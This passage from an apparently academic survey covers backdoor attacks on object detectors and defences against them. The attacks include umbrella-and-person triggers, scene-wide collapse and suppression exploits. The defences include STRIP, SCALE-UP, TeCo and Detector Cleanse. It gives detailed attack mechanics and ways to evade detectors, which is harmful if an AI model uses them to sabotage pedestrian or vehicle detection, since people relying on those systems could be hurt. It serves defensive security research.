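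They also printed the face on a real T-shirt and filmed nine videos with a phone, in a corridor and on a rooftop, some in rain. The detector missed the wearer in 36 to 78% of cases, about 60% on average, compared with 3 to 22% for an ordinary backdoored detector and 1 to 5% for a clean one. The clean detector's low miss rate shows that poor visibility explains few of the misses.

These videos show that a backdoor trained on pasted triggers can work physically, although Doan and colleagues found that pasted triggers failed on road footage. Qian and colleagues also pasted their triggers into training images, and their attack often worked on film once they had varied the size and added disturbances. Pasting may still make the attack less effective, since the T-shirt backdoor trained on photographs of the real shirt did much better, although in other scenes and on other detectors.

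### Repeating the trigger across the image

An attacker who can edit the image file can also make the trigger independent of position by repeating it across the whole image. *AnywhereDoor* (Lu, Shan and colleagues, 2025) does this with a small, faint pattern, so every part of the image the detector processes contains the pattern. This matters for two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN, which classify one region at a time and might otherwise receive only a fragment of a large trigger.

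The attack also lets the attacker choose the effect while the detector is in use. A generator produces a different pattern for each effect, such as hiding all buses or relabelling people as bottles. The attacker can choose from 384 effects with the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC and 6,324 with the 80 classes of COCO. The generator builds each pattern from two parts, one for what should vanish and one for what should appear, so the detector does not have to memorise every pattern separately.

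On PASCAL VOC, the attack that hides every object worked in at least 96.6% of cases on Faster R-CNN, DETR and YOLOv3. The attack that relabels one chosen class as another worked in 81% of cases on Faster R-CNN, 83% on DETR and 52% on YOLOv3. On COCO, it worked in only 31 to 60% of cases. When Lu and colleagues removed the repetition, the attacks on single classes became much weaker.

AnywhereDoor repeats its trigger across the whole image, so the detector never has to recognise a single copy in an unfamiliar place. Despite its name, it has therefore not shown that one small patch works wherever it appears. The tests were also only digital, and a physical trigger such as a mug or a sticker could not cover the whole picture.

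### How BadDet+ removes the true label

Varying the trigger during training teaches a detector to recognise it, but the attack can still fail if the detector keeps reporting the real object. In the original attacks of Chan and colleagues, the detector gave many triggered objects both their true label and the false one. BadDet+ (January 2026) is designed to remove the true label. The attacker must control the training process, because BadDet+ changes how the detector learns as well as the data it learns from.

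The true label can survive in Faster R-CNN and FCOS because they match several overlapping predictions to the same object during training, which spreads the training signal to change the label across all of them. If just one prediction keeps a high score for "stop sign", a stop-sign box can remain in the output beside the false one. DINO matches each object to a single prediction, which concentrates the signal, so the true label disappears more often.

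BadDet+ adds a penalty for confidence in the true class to predictions that overlap a triggered object. The penalty pushes the true-class score down strongly while it is high and only weakly once it is low. The penalty is zero for objects without the trigger, which helps preserve ordinary performance. If the true-class score falls and no other label replaces it, the detector stops reporting the object. In a misclassification attack, the detector reports the object under the attacker's label.

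The effect on the competition between labels is easy to calculate for detectors such as Faster R-CNN, which turn raw class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Let $p_y$ be the probability of the true class and $p_c$ that of any other class. If training lowers the raw score of the true class by $\gamma$ and leaves the others alone, their ratio changes as follows:

$$\frac{p_c}{p_y}\;\longrightarrow\;e^{\gamma}\,\frac{p_c}{p_y}$$

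Suppose a prediction gives "stop sign" 95% and "person" 5%. Lowering the stop-sign logit by 3 multiplies the ratio of "person" to "stop sign" by about 20, which puts "person" just ahead at 51%.

On COCO, detectors attacked with BadDet+ still gave the true label to at most 3.2% of triggered objects, compared with at least 45% for the original attack. The disappearance version succeeded in at least 96.5% of cases. Without the penalty, disappearance is hard to teach because training treats the hidden object as background, and detectors produce so many background predictions that the few from triggered objects have little influence. The penalty gives those few predictions a direct influence on training.

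### Fixed and random placement, stamped and photographed signs

BadDet+ argues mathematically that a backdoor should ignore the trigger's position and size. The argument assumes that training varies both and that the detector's internal features shift and scale with the image. Real detectors meet the second condition only approximately because of border effects and coarse grids, so measurements are better evidence than the proof.

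Detectors were trained on street photographs with a blue square digitally stamped on the traffic signs. In the fixed condition, a separate detector was trained for each arrangement of the square: always high on the sign, always low, or in both places. In the random condition, the square could be anywhere on the sign. These tests varied the trigger's position on the object, whereas DETOUR varied its position in the picture.

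The table gives the success rate of BadDet+ at making signs disappear, in percent. The last two columns come from photographs of signs that physically carried the trigger. The trigger in these photographs was always high, low or in both places, so "random" in those columns refers only to its position during training.

| Detector | Stamped, fixed | Stamped, random | Photographed, fixed | Photographed, random |
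|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.8 | 83.7 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.9 | 89.4 | 62.0 | 63.2 |
| DINO | 97.8 | 92.3 | 85.2 | 76.8 |
| YOLOv5 | 93.0 | 87.1 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

Random placement lowered BadDet+'s attack success by 5 to 10 points on stamped images. Switching from stamped images to photographed signs lowered it much more. With fixed placement, success fell from 94% to 60% on FCOS and from 98% to 85% on DINO. On the photographs, training with random placement raised success slightly for three detectors and lowered it for DINO, though differences of one to three points could be chance. Varying the position of a stamped square in training evidently does not make the backdoor robust to everything that changes when the trigger is photographed.

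Several older attacks depended far more on placement. When the stamped trigger moved to random places, the success rate of the untargeted disappearance attack fell from 65% to 23% on YOLOv5, from 62% to 33% on FCOS and from 28% to 8% on DINO. A variant of it fell from 65% to 17% on YOLOv5 but only from 94% to 87% on DINO. MORPHING, the attack by Doan and colleagues, fell from 71% to 38% at mislabelling signs on Faster R-CNN. Its disappearance version succeeded only 13% of the time on that detector even with fixed placement, so its rate could not fall much.

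The success rate alone understates how much random placement weakened the original BadDet misclassification attack. On FCOS, it fell only from 93% to 85%, but the share of signs that kept their true label rose from 34% to 67%. The next table compares the two attacks after training with random placement. "False" is the percentage of signs that got the attacker's label, and "true" is the percentage that kept their own.

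| Detector | Attack | Stamped: false | Stamped: true | Photographed: false | Photographed: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | BadDet | 84.9 | 67.0 | 73.5 | 84.3 |
| FCOS | BadDet+ | 93.1 | 17.0 | 80.6 | 39.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | BadDet | 94.0 | 97.9 | 97.8 | 99.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | BadDet+ | 97.0 | 9.1 | 85.8 | 28.8 |
| DINO | BadDet | 83.4 | 14.4 | 75.2 | 28.7 |
| DINO | BadDet+ | 90.4 | 5.4 | 80.8 | 19.0 |
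| YOLOv5 | BadDet | 93.3 | 7.6 | 81.2 | 17.9 |
| YOLOv5 | BadDet+ | 87.0 | 14.0 | 67.4 | 34.6 |

On Faster R-CNN, BadDet added a false label to almost every sign but removed very few of the true labels. BadDet+ removed most of the true labels, but 29% of the photographed signs kept theirs on Faster R-CNN, and 40% did on FCOS.

The exception is YOLOv5, on which the older attack produced more false labels and left fewer true ones, for both stamped and photographed signs. BadDet+ suggests that YOLOv5's ordinary training already penalizes even modest confidence in a label that is wrong according to the training data. The extra penalty would then duplicate this pressure and could push the scores to extremes that fit the training images too closely. The paper did not test this explanation separately.

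Green, red, yellow and multicoloured trigger squares worked about as well as the blue one, and often slightly better. Retraining the detector on 50 or 100 clean images left much of the backdoor intact, and the disappearance attack still succeeded in more than 40% of cases in most tests. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, weakened the attacks only when it was strong enough to harm ordinary detection too. A backdoor that tolerates so much change is harder to disrupt by altering the image, but a defender can measure its unusual stability as a possible sign of the attack.

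## Triggers made of several objects, and triggers that affect the whole scene

A defender could in principle find a single-object trigger, such as a shirt, a mug or a sticker, and remove it from the picture. Some backdoors respond to a combination of objects, none of which has any effect by itself. Others respond to one object but disrupt the detection of everything in view.

### Combinations of ordinary things

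Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, trained models to give wrong outputs when two familiar things appear together. Their face-recognition model names person C whenever persons A and B are both in the picture. Their detectors, versions of YOLOv3, report a traffic light when a person holds an umbrella overhead. Any photographs of A and B can activate the backdoor, whereas a backdoor trained on one fixed picture of a face may not respond to the same face in profile. The attack succeeded in 76.5% of cases on average across seven tasks, one of which used text. *Clean-image Backdoor* also uses a combination of classes as the trigger, but its attacker changes only the training labels, not the images.

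The weather can also be part of the combination. In *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023), a backdoored YOLOv4 missed a person in a blue T-shirt in 87 of 100 rainy images, but in 5 of 100 images without rain. It missed people in other clothes in 4 of 100 rainy images. A tester who used the right shirt but filmed on a dry day would see few misses.

### A person under an umbrella

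Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *CIS-BA*, returned to the umbrella but defined the trigger as a geometric relation between two boxes. Let $l$, $r$, $t$ and $b$ be the left, right, top and bottom edges of a box, measured from the top left corner of the image, with $p$ for the person and $u$ for the umbrella. The trigger is present when

$$l_u<l_p,\qquad r_p<r_u,\qquad t_u<t_p<b_u$$

The umbrella's box must extend past the person's on both sides, and the top of the person's box must lie between the top and bottom of the umbrella's. An open umbrella held overhead meets these conditions, but a folded one carried in the hand does not. When the conditions are met, the detector either labels the person a "stop sign" or misses the person, depending on which version of the attack it learned.

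The relation holds when position and distance change because it depends only on which of two numbers is larger. Moving the pair across the picture adds the same amount to all the horizontal or vertical coordinates, and moving it away from the camera shrinks all the lengths by nearly the same factor, so neither changes the order of the edges. Turning the pair on the spot also has little effect, because an open umbrella is wider than a body and looks about equally wide from every side. The relation may not hold when the camera looks steeply down, because the umbrella may then hide the person. The tests included only horizontal turns.

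The detector still has to learn this relation from examples. COCO contains many photographs of different people under different umbrellas, so the attacker only had to change their labels. The outputs of YOLOv3's internal grids suggest that it learned the combination. In a picture of three people, the medium grid gave a high "stop sign" score only to the one under the umbrella. The finest grid did not give that person a high score, probably because each of its cells covers too little of the scene to include both objects.

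Zhao and colleagues filmed nine videos with a phone. In the first six, the umbrella stays in place while the conditions vary. In the last three, the umbrella moves in and out of the triggering position, and the people and umbrellas change. The table gives percentage success rates over the frames in which the relation held.

| Video | Conditions | YOLOv3: relabelled | YOLOv3: vanished | YOLOv8: relabelled | YOLOv8: vanished |
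|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Indoors, 1–11 m, turning up to 90° each way | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | Backlit corridor, 4–12 m | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | Strong sun, 3–9 m, turning | 99.6 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 |
| 4 | Shade and strong sun, 4–8 m | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | Indoors, 5.5 m, full turn | 99.9 | 100 | 95.7 | 96.5 |
| 6 | Indoors, 1–17 m | 98.7 | 98.3 | 99.5 | 96.4 |
| 7 | Moving umbrella, 5.5 m | 98.8 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 97.1 |
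| 8 | The same, another person | 99.4 | 96.5 | 98.1 | 98.8 |
| 9 | The same, another umbrella | 95.7 | 93.0 | 92.5 | 91.9 |

The averages are above 98% for the first six videos and above 95% for the last three. The nine videos total less than five minutes of footage and cover one kind of relation. Zhao and colleagues do not report how often a clean detector misses the same people. The frames with the umbrella out of position are a partial control. YOLOv3 missed the person in an average of 0.5% of these frames, and YOLOv8 in 1.6%. They were all filmed indoors at 5.5 metres, so they do not measure how often the detectors miss people at 17 metres.

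The detector's response does not change sharply at the boundary that the inequalities define. In video 9, YOLOv8 relabelled the person in 11% of the frames in which the relation did not hold. Both these false activations and the failed attacks occurred mostly when an edge of one box was close to the limit. An attacker therefore has to hold the umbrella well inside the permitted range or use a larger one.

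The backdoor can also attack both objects at once. On YOLOv3, it relabelled the person and the umbrella together in nearly every triggered frame and made both disappear in 95.4%.

Using common objects as triggers makes the backdoor easier to discover. A rare cartoon shirt is unlikely to appear in a buyer's test images, but about 1.5% of COCO's training photographs contain the umbrella trigger. If the 5,000 validation images are similar, about 75 should set off the backdoor. That is too few to show in the overall score, and mAP at an IoU of 0.5 fell by at most 0.9 points. But a tester who looked only at people under umbrellas would see the failure at once, and someone using the detector on a rainy day might too.

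### Phantom and the competition between boxes

*Phantom* (Huo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser relation, in which two objects only have to overlap in the picture. In its main example, a person stands in front of a sheep. The detector then labels the sheep "dog", moves its box to one side, fails to detect it, or detects an object that isn't there, depending on the version of the attack.

Phantom exploits non-maximum suppression, the step that deletes a box if it overlaps a more confident one too much. The backdoored detector produces an extra "dog" candidate beside the sheep and ranks the person's confidence above the sheep's and the sheep's above the dog's. Suppose that all three boxes are the same size, the dog's lies a fifth of a width to the right of the sheep's, and the person's a fifth to the left. The IoU is 0.67 between sheep and dog, 0.67 between person and sheep, and 0.43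 between person and dog. With a threshold of 0.5, two outcomes are possible:

- Without the person, the sheep's box deletes the dog's, and the output is correct.
- With the person, the person's box deletes the sheep's. The dog's box overlaps the person's too little to be deleted, so it stays in the output.

The conditions can also be narrow. In this example, the person's box has to be between 13% and 33% of a box width to the left of the sheep's. If it is closer, it deletes both other boxes, and if it is further away, it deletes neither. Huo and colleagues report that the attack is highly sensitive to the trigger's size and location.

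Suppression probably explains only part of the effect. The usual version compares only boxes with the same label, so a "person" box could not delete a "sheep" box unless the software compares boxes across classes. The overlaps in some of the outdoor demonstrations also seem too small. A pedestrian half a metre wide in front of an ordinary car seen head-on reaches an IoU of about 0.33 at most, well below the usual threshold. The detector may therefore also have learned to lower the victim's score whenever the two objects overlap. However, Huo and colleagues found that the attack does not work on DETR, which has no suppression step, so suppression seems to matter. The supplement to *Phantom* mentions success on an unnamed transformer-based detector.

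The table gives Phantom's success rates on digital images, in percent, first on COCO and then on PASCAL VOC.

| Detector | Wrong label | Shifted box | False object | Vanished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 83.1 / 90.7 | 83.1 / 93.8 | 83.1 / 93.8 | 81.5 / 94.8 |
| YOLOv9 | 81.5 / 93.8 | 78.5 / 93.8 | 78.5 / 92.8 | 83.1 / 96.9 |
| YOLOv11 | 83.1 / 92.8 | 80.0 / 92.8 | 78.5 / 94.8 | 87.7 / 94.8 |
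| YOLOv12 | 89.2 / 98.0 | 83.1 / 94.8 | 89.2 / 95.6 | 87.7 / 96.9 |

The COCO rates are all multiples of 1/65, so each was probably calculated from 65 cases, and a difference of three points amounts to only two cases. Overall mAP stayed within about half a point of the clean models, but average precision for the victim class fell by 10 to 19 points on COCO in the versions that shift a box or add a false object. The relabelling version hardly changed the victim class's average precision despite succeeding in more than 80% of triggered cases, so most of the images used to measure it probably contained no trigger. If so, a buyer who checked average precision for each class separately would have a good chance of noticing the other two versions.

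The physical evidence is weaker than for the umbrella. Huo and colleagues show outdoor scenes in which a real car is the trigger and a pedestrian is the victim. When the two overlap, the detector labels the pedestrian a "pizza", gives them a random label or returns no box for them. Huo and colleagues describe the disappearance as stable across viewpoints and distances, but they report no success rate for these demonstrations.

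### One trigger, the whole scene

In global misclassification, an early scene-wide attack, one trigger relabels every object in the picture. Chan and colleagues always put this trigger in the top left corner. In *Detector Collapse*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried to make the detector useless whenever the trigger is anywhere in view. The attacker must control the training to do this.

Their attack has two versions, SPONGE and BLINDING. SPONGE raises the detector's estimate that each part of the picture contains an object, which fills the output with false boxes. It also makes the boxes small, so they overlap less and suppression removes fewer of them. BLINDING teaches the detector to treat everything as background and to spread its confidence over many classes, so few boxes pass the confidence filter.

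The next table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5, in percent, on images with one randomly placed trigger.

| Detector and dataset | Clean detector | SPONGE | BLINDING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 53.8 | 0.8 | 14.2 |
| YOLOv5, COCO | 50.1 | 3.7 | 17.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 73.6 | 1.1 | 18.5 |
| YOLOv5, VOC | 77.2 | 5.1 | 28.4 |

When the trigger was placed at random, global misclassification lowered mAP on COCO only to 34.0% for Faster R-CNN and 23.5% for YOLOv5. False boxes also lower mAP, so the detector may still have found some real objects despite SPONGE's near-zero scores. Zhang, Hu and colleagues infer from BLINDING's scores that the attack hides most objects, but they did not count the missing ones.

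SPONGE also slows the detector down, because suppression may have to compare every pair of boxes. For $n$ boxes, that takes up to $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 45 for ten boxes and almost 500,000 for a thousand. An earlier adversarial attack, *Phantom Sponges*, overloaded suppression in a similar way without a backdoor. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that processing takes 7 to 10 times as long on average, but ordinary processors, which are slow to begin with, dominate that average. On a fast graphics card, YOLOv5 went from 6.3 to 137.5 milliseconds per COCO image, about 22 times as long. A car at 80 km/h would travel 3 metres between processed frames instead of 14 centimetres.

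For the physical tests, they filmed a trigger in five zones at angles from 15 to 165 degrees and in five zones at distances from 1 to 5 metres. They compared a backdoor trained on one fixed picture of a basketball with a backdoor trained on many computer-generated variations of the ball, which they tested with a real ball. The table gives success rates for YOLOv5 in percent, without separating flooding from blinding.

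| Trigger | Zone 1 | Zone 2 | Zone 3 | Zone 4 | Zone 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed picture, by angle | 15.0 | 54.8 | 95.0 | 60.3 | 14.3 | 47.9 |
| Real ball, by angle | 58.5 | 85.0 | 91.5 | 86.3 | 60.0 | 76.3 |
| Fixed picture, by distance | 53.9 | 90.1 | 39.6 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 37.6 |
| Real ball, by distance | 53.7 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 86.7 | 40.5 | 75.0 |

Zhang, Hu and colleagues credit the varied training for the improvement. The trigger's shape must also have helped, at least with changes in angle, because a ball looks round from every side while a flat picture looks narrower as it turns. Even the real ball worked in only 40.5% of cases in the farthest distance zone, which extends to just 5 metres. The umbrella attack still worked at 17 metres, though on other detectors and with a much larger trigger.

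### What a defender can no longer rely on

Many defences look for a compact trigger, either by searching for a small patch that changes the model's output or by covering parts of the image until the odd behaviour stops. When the trigger is a person under an umbrella, there is no such patch to find. Covering the umbrella would stop the attack, but it would also hide a real object that belongs in the scene and is not suspicious in itself. If the backdoor removes both the person and the umbrella from the output, the remaining boxes do not show that an umbrella was there.

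Detector Collapse uses a compact trigger, a basketball, and covering it should restore normal detection. The trigger is hard to find, though, because the errors are all over the picture. A sticker that hides the pedestrian wearing it is easier to find because it is in the same place as the error.

A defender also cannot assume that an attack has a single victim. ODSCAN, Cheng and colleagues' model scanner, searches for a local trigger that affects particular classes, and Wang and colleagues found that it classified all 216 models with scene-wide backdoors as clean. Monitoring one important class, such as pedestrians, helps little against Lu and colleagues' attack, because the attacker chooses the victim while the detector is running. When every object vanishes at once, the image has no unaffected object to use as a reference.

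A defender can detect flooding without knowing the trigger, by counting boxes or measuring how long the detector takes to run. Blinding is harder to recognise from a single image, because an empty list of boxes is also the correct output for an empty road.

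## Comparing altered copies of one image

A single output cannot show whether a road is empty or a backdoor has hidden a pedestrian, so a defender needs a second output for comparison. The easiest way to get one is to alter the image, for example by mirroring it, brightening it or blending another picture into it, and run the detector again. This requires no extra camera and no access to the detector's parameters. Most of these checks come from research on classifiers, where they work well, but several have done little better than guessing on detectors.

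### The steps of a consistency check

A consistency check has five steps:

1. Make several views of the scene.
2. Run the detector on each view.
3. Match the boxes that belong to the same object in different views.
4. Compute a statistic that measures how far the matched boxes agree.
5. Compare the statistic with a threshold, and flag the image if it falls on the suspicious side.

Before comparing boxes from a mirrored copy with those from the original, the defender has to map them back, because mirroring an image of width $W$ moves a box's left and right edges from $l$ and $r$ to $W-r$ and $W-l$. Two boxes might then count as a match if they have the same label and an IoU of at least 0.5. A box without a match may belong to an object that vanished, but the detector may also have drawn the second box badly or scored it just below the confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, for example,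 a pedestrian who scores 0.51 in one copy and 0.49 in the next seems to vanish, although the score has barely changed.

The statistic can be the share of views in which an object keeps its label, the variance of its confidence, or the entropy of its class probabilities, which measures how widely they spread. Defenders usually have to set the threshold on clean images alone, because they have no examples of the trigger. Classifiers return one label for the whole image, so they do not need the matching step. This is one reason checks designed for classifiers are hard to transfer to detectors.

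### Two opposite warning signs

Suppose a sticker hides a pedestrian from the detector only when the sticker is near the left edge of the image. Mirroring the image moves the sticker to the right edge, where it no longer works, so the detector finds the pedestrian in the mirrored copy but not in the original. If the trigger is instead a mug that works almost anywhere in the image, the detector misses the pedestrian in both copies, and its results agree. When the alteration is strong enough to disrupt ordinary detections, the results for the image with the mug agree more than those for a clean image would.

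Li and colleagues proposed a defence that flips or shrinks the whole image before the classifier processes it, since the user does not know where the trigger is. This probably leaves the trigger in a place, or at a size, where it no longer works. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, adds that the defence needs neither extra data nor changes to the model. The defence by itself only disables the trigger, but a defender can also compare the outputs before and after the change to check whether they are consistent. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* recommends comparing detections across scales, altered copies and video frames to catch triggers that work only in certain views or positions.

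A small calculation shows how much depends on the trigger. Suppose that a defender makes five views and that the backdoor works in each of them with probability $p$, independently of the others. The views agree if it works in all five or fails in all five, so the chance that they disagree is

$$1-p^5-(1-p)^5$$

For a clean object, $p$ is the chance that the detector finds it in a given view.

| Case | $p$ | Chance that five views disagree |
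|---|---|---|
| Fragile trigger | 60% | 91% |
| Robust trigger | 98% | 10% |
| Clean object | 95% | 23% |

A defender who flags every disagreement catches the fragile trigger in 91% of cases but also flags 23% of clean objects. The same rule catches the robust trigger in only 10% of cases, which is less often than it flags clean objects. Flagging full agreement instead catches the robust trigger in 90% of cases, but it also flags 77% of clean objects. The AUROC is 0.84 for the fragile trigger when disagreement is the warning sign, and 0.57 for the robust trigger when agreement is.

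Harsher alterations can make agreement between copies more informative. If the defender alters the copies so heavily that the detector finds a clean object in only 60% of them, while the trigger still works in 98%, the AUROC for the robust trigger rises from 0.57 to 0.91. The defender therefore needs an alteration that disturbs clean objects far more than it disturbs the trigger.

Tests on classifiers show both effects. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared several defences on a trigger that always looks the same and on one whose position and appearance may differ between training and use. ShrinkPad is a transformation defence from *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, while STRIP and SCALE-UP treat agreement as the warning sign. The table gives the AUROC on two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and then Tiny ImageNet.

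| Defence | Fixed trigger | Varying trigger |
|---|---|---|
| ShrinkPad | 0.951 / 0.871 | 0.631 / 0.672 |
| STRIP | 0.989 / 0.959 | 0.971 / 0.959 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.971 / 0.936 | 0.969 / 0.939 |

ShrinkPad lost much of its accuracy once the trigger no longer depended on one position and look. The other two methods were hardly affected.

### Views that agree because they share a scene

The calculation assumes independent views, but copies of one image share its distance, lighting and viewing angle. A sticker that is too small to work in one copy is probably too small in the others. If the five views share a single outcome in half of the scenes and are independent in the rest, the chances of disagreement in the table all fall by half. The check then detects the fragile trigger in only 46% of cases.

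*GHOSTSPLAT* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect in a backdoored 3D reconstruction model. The model uses feed-forward Gaussian splatting, which builds a 3D scene from a few photographs so that software can show it from new viewpoints. The researchers trained the model to add a false object at a chosen point in space whenever the photographs contain a faint pattern. In one test, only one of the two input photographs contained the pattern, and the false object appeared in 56% of the new views (each of the 200 scenes was shown from about five new viewpoints).

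If the views were independent, a 56% success rate would make them disagree in 93% of the scenes. But the object appeared in every view of 52% of the scenes, which leaves so few successes for the others that at most about a fifth of all scenes can have contained both outcomes. The 56% rate therefore made the trigger look far more fragile than it was within any one scene.

Gao, Ding and colleagues also tested a defence that compares five views and keeps the median, which removes anything present in only one view. The defence removed a false object they had added to a single view, lowering the success rate from 100% to 0%. The backdoor's own false object was at the same position in space in every view, and its success rate stayed at 98%.

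The median failed because the model generates every view from one 3D scene that includes the false object, so the views already agree and there is no inconsistency to correct. Gao, Ding and colleagues prove more generally that if a defence only replaces a set of views with the nearest consistent set, it leaves every output of the model unchanged, malicious or not. Removing the false object requires other information, such as a trusted reference image or knowledge of what belongs in the scene.

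Reconstruction is an extreme case, and the trigger in these tests was digital. An object detector processes each image separately, so its outputs need not agree across views. But a trigger that works from every side and at every distance would still make them largely agree, and a majority vote among the views would then confirm the error.

### Blending in other pictures

*STRIP* looks for a trigger whose effect stays stable when the image is altered. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) illustrate this by blending a picture of a handwritten 8 with pictures of a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. The classifier gives these blends quite different labels. When the 8 carries a small square as the trigger, the classifier labels every blend a 7, the attacker's choice.

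For each incoming image, STRIP makes $N$ copies and blends each with a different clean picture. The classifier returns a probability for each of its $M$ classes, and STRIP computes the average entropy of these probabilities:

$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

Here $y_{n,i}$ is the probability of class $i$ for copy $n$. If one class has 98% and another 2%, the entropy is 0.14 bits. If ten classes have 10% each, it is 3.3 bits. STRIP flags the image when $H$ is abnormally low.

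The formula measures how widely the probabilities spread within each copy, so two copies with different labels at 100% each would also have an entropy of zero. The method works because a blend of two clean pictures usually contains evidence for two classes, which spreads the probabilities, while a strong trigger outweighs the evidence for both.

To set the threshold, Gao, Xu and colleagues measure the entropy of clean images, assume it follows a normal distribution and choose the value that only 1% of clean images should fall below. In one test on CIFAR-10, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, which put the threshold at 0.28. With 100 copies per image, STRIP missed no triggered images in four of five tests and 1.85% in the fifth. It also detected a cartoon trigger blended over the whole picture.

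STRIP works poorly against triggers that depend on what else is in the picture. Gao, Xu and colleagues trained a backdoor to work on only seven of CIFAR-10's ten classes. It succeeded on 98% of triggered images from those classes, but on only 20% of ships and 12% of trucks. The entropy of triggered images still differed from that of clean ones, but a defender without triggered examples would not know where to set the threshold. Gao, Xu and colleagues conclude that STRIP appears to be ineffective against such backdoors. This seriously limits its use on object detectors, where many backdoors affect only one class of object or need a second object nearby.

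Blending can also destroy the trigger's effect. *MISA* (2021) shows backdoored models that no longer respond to the trigger after STRIP blends a clean picture into the image. For some of these models, the entropies of clean and triggered images overlap so much that no threshold separates them. In one example, the triggered images have higher entropy than the clean ones, although STRIP flags images with low entropy.

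### Brightening and damaging the image

SCALE-UP needs only the predicted label, not the probabilities. It multiplies all pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 and cuts off anything above the maximum. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a dark pixel of 0.1 becomes 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and finally 1, while a pixel of 0.4 turns fully bright at the first step. SCALE-UP then computes the share of copies that keep the original label:

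$$\mathrm{SPC}(x)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n\in S}\mathbf{1}\{C(n\cdot x)=C(x)\}$$

$C$ is the classifier and $S$ is the set of five factors. A high share is suspicious because brightening usually changes the label of a clean image but seldom weakens a trigger, as Li and colleagues had already observed. Clean images of some classes also keep their labels when brightened, so a second version of SCALE-UP compares each image with about 100 clean images of its predicted class. This version had an average AUROC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on Tiny ImageNet against six attacks.

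An attacker who knows about SCALE-UP can train the backdoor to ignore brightened triggers. When Guo and colleagues tried this, SCALE-UP's AUROC fell to 0.47. But the new trigger often failed when they added a little random noise to the image, while the original trigger had hardly been affected. Training the backdoor to avoid abnormal agreement between copies had made it fragile, so a check for disagreement might have caught it.

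TeCo measures how much a trigger's robustness varies across kinds of image corruption. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* that clean images withstand most kinds about equally well. A triggered image may keep the attacker's label under one kind of corruption at full strength but lose it under a small amount of another.

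TeCo applies 15 kinds of damage to an image, such as noise, blur and reduced contrast, each at five levels of severity. For each kind, it records the lowest level at which the label changes, or 6 if the label never changes. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers, and a high score suggests that the image contains a trigger. For example, a clean image whose label changes at level 3 for eight kinds of damage and at level 4 for the other seven would score 0.5. A triggered image that keeps its label at every level for ten kinds but loses it at level 1 for the other five would score 2.4.

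TeCo's average AUROC was 0.94 across seven attacks, five datasets and several types of classifier. Liu, Li and colleagues also tested STRIP, whose AUROC was between 0.25 and 0.43 in nine of ten settings against an attack that uses a different trigger for every image, so triggered images usually had higher entropy than clean ones.

Attackers can sometimes evade TeCo too. Liu, Li and colleagues trained backdoors so that images with the trigger withstand damage as clean images do. They report that this weakens the attack, and the success rate of a simple patch did fall from 95% to between 30% and 74%. But for an attack with invisible triggers, the same training lowered TeCo's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.87 to 0.59. That attack still succeeded in 92% of cases, and the classifier's ordinary accuracy fell by only three points. On two other datasets, TeCo still detected the invisible-trigger attack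 trained this way, with an AUROC of 0.91.

Processing several copies of each image takes time. *DetectViT* (2026) measured up to 4.29 seconds per image for such methods on transformer-based models. SCALE-UP is much faster because it makes only five copies and can process them together, which slowed the classifier by about 5%. TeCo needs 75 copies. Processing them one by one would take almost half a second with a YOLOv5 that takes 6.3 milliseconds per image, but a camera at ten frames per second leaves only a tenth of a second for each frame.

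### Testing one box at a time

Chan and colleagues first tried to use STRIP on a detector by averaging the entropy of all the boxes in the image. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, this method missed at least 30% of triggered images for each of their four attack goals.

Averaging entropy over all the boxes in a picture makes a single false box harder to detect. In their tests, the entropy of clean boxes had a mean of about 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Suppose a picture contains nine clean boxes and a false one with an entropy of 0.05. The false box's entropy is more than three standard deviations below the mean, but it lowers the average of the ten boxes only from 0.55 to 0.50. The average of ten clean boxes would often vary that much by chance.

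Their own method, Detector Cleanse, tests each box separately. It blends each of 100 small samples from clean objects of various classes into a region of the box, then averages the entropy of the box's class probabilities over the 100 altered versions. If any box's average lies outside the interval from $m-\Delta$ to $m+\Delta$, Detector Cleanse flags the image and reports that box as the likely position of the trigger. The centre $m$ is near the mean for clean boxes, and $\Delta$ is about two standard deviations, or 0.3.

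The interval has both a lower and an upper bound because the attacks change the entropy in opposite directions. In generation and misclassification attacks, the trigger keeps the attacker's label stable no matter what the defender blends in, so the entropy is too low. A disappearance attack lowers the probability of the true class and spreads the rest more evenly, so the entropy is too high.

Chan and colleagues tested Detector Cleanse on a Faster R-CNN with 500 clean and 500 triggered images. With $\Delta=0.3$, its accuracy was 91.0% for generation, 88.6% for regional misclassification, 82.6% for global misclassification and 87.3% for disappearance. For generation, they reported 4.1% missed triggers and 4.9% false alarms. These rates and the accuracy add up to 100%, so they seem to be shares of all 1,000 images. As shares of the 500 images in each group, the error rates would be twice as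 high, with 8% of triggered images missed and 10% of clean images flagged. For disappearance, the same calculation gives 15% missed and 10% flagged.

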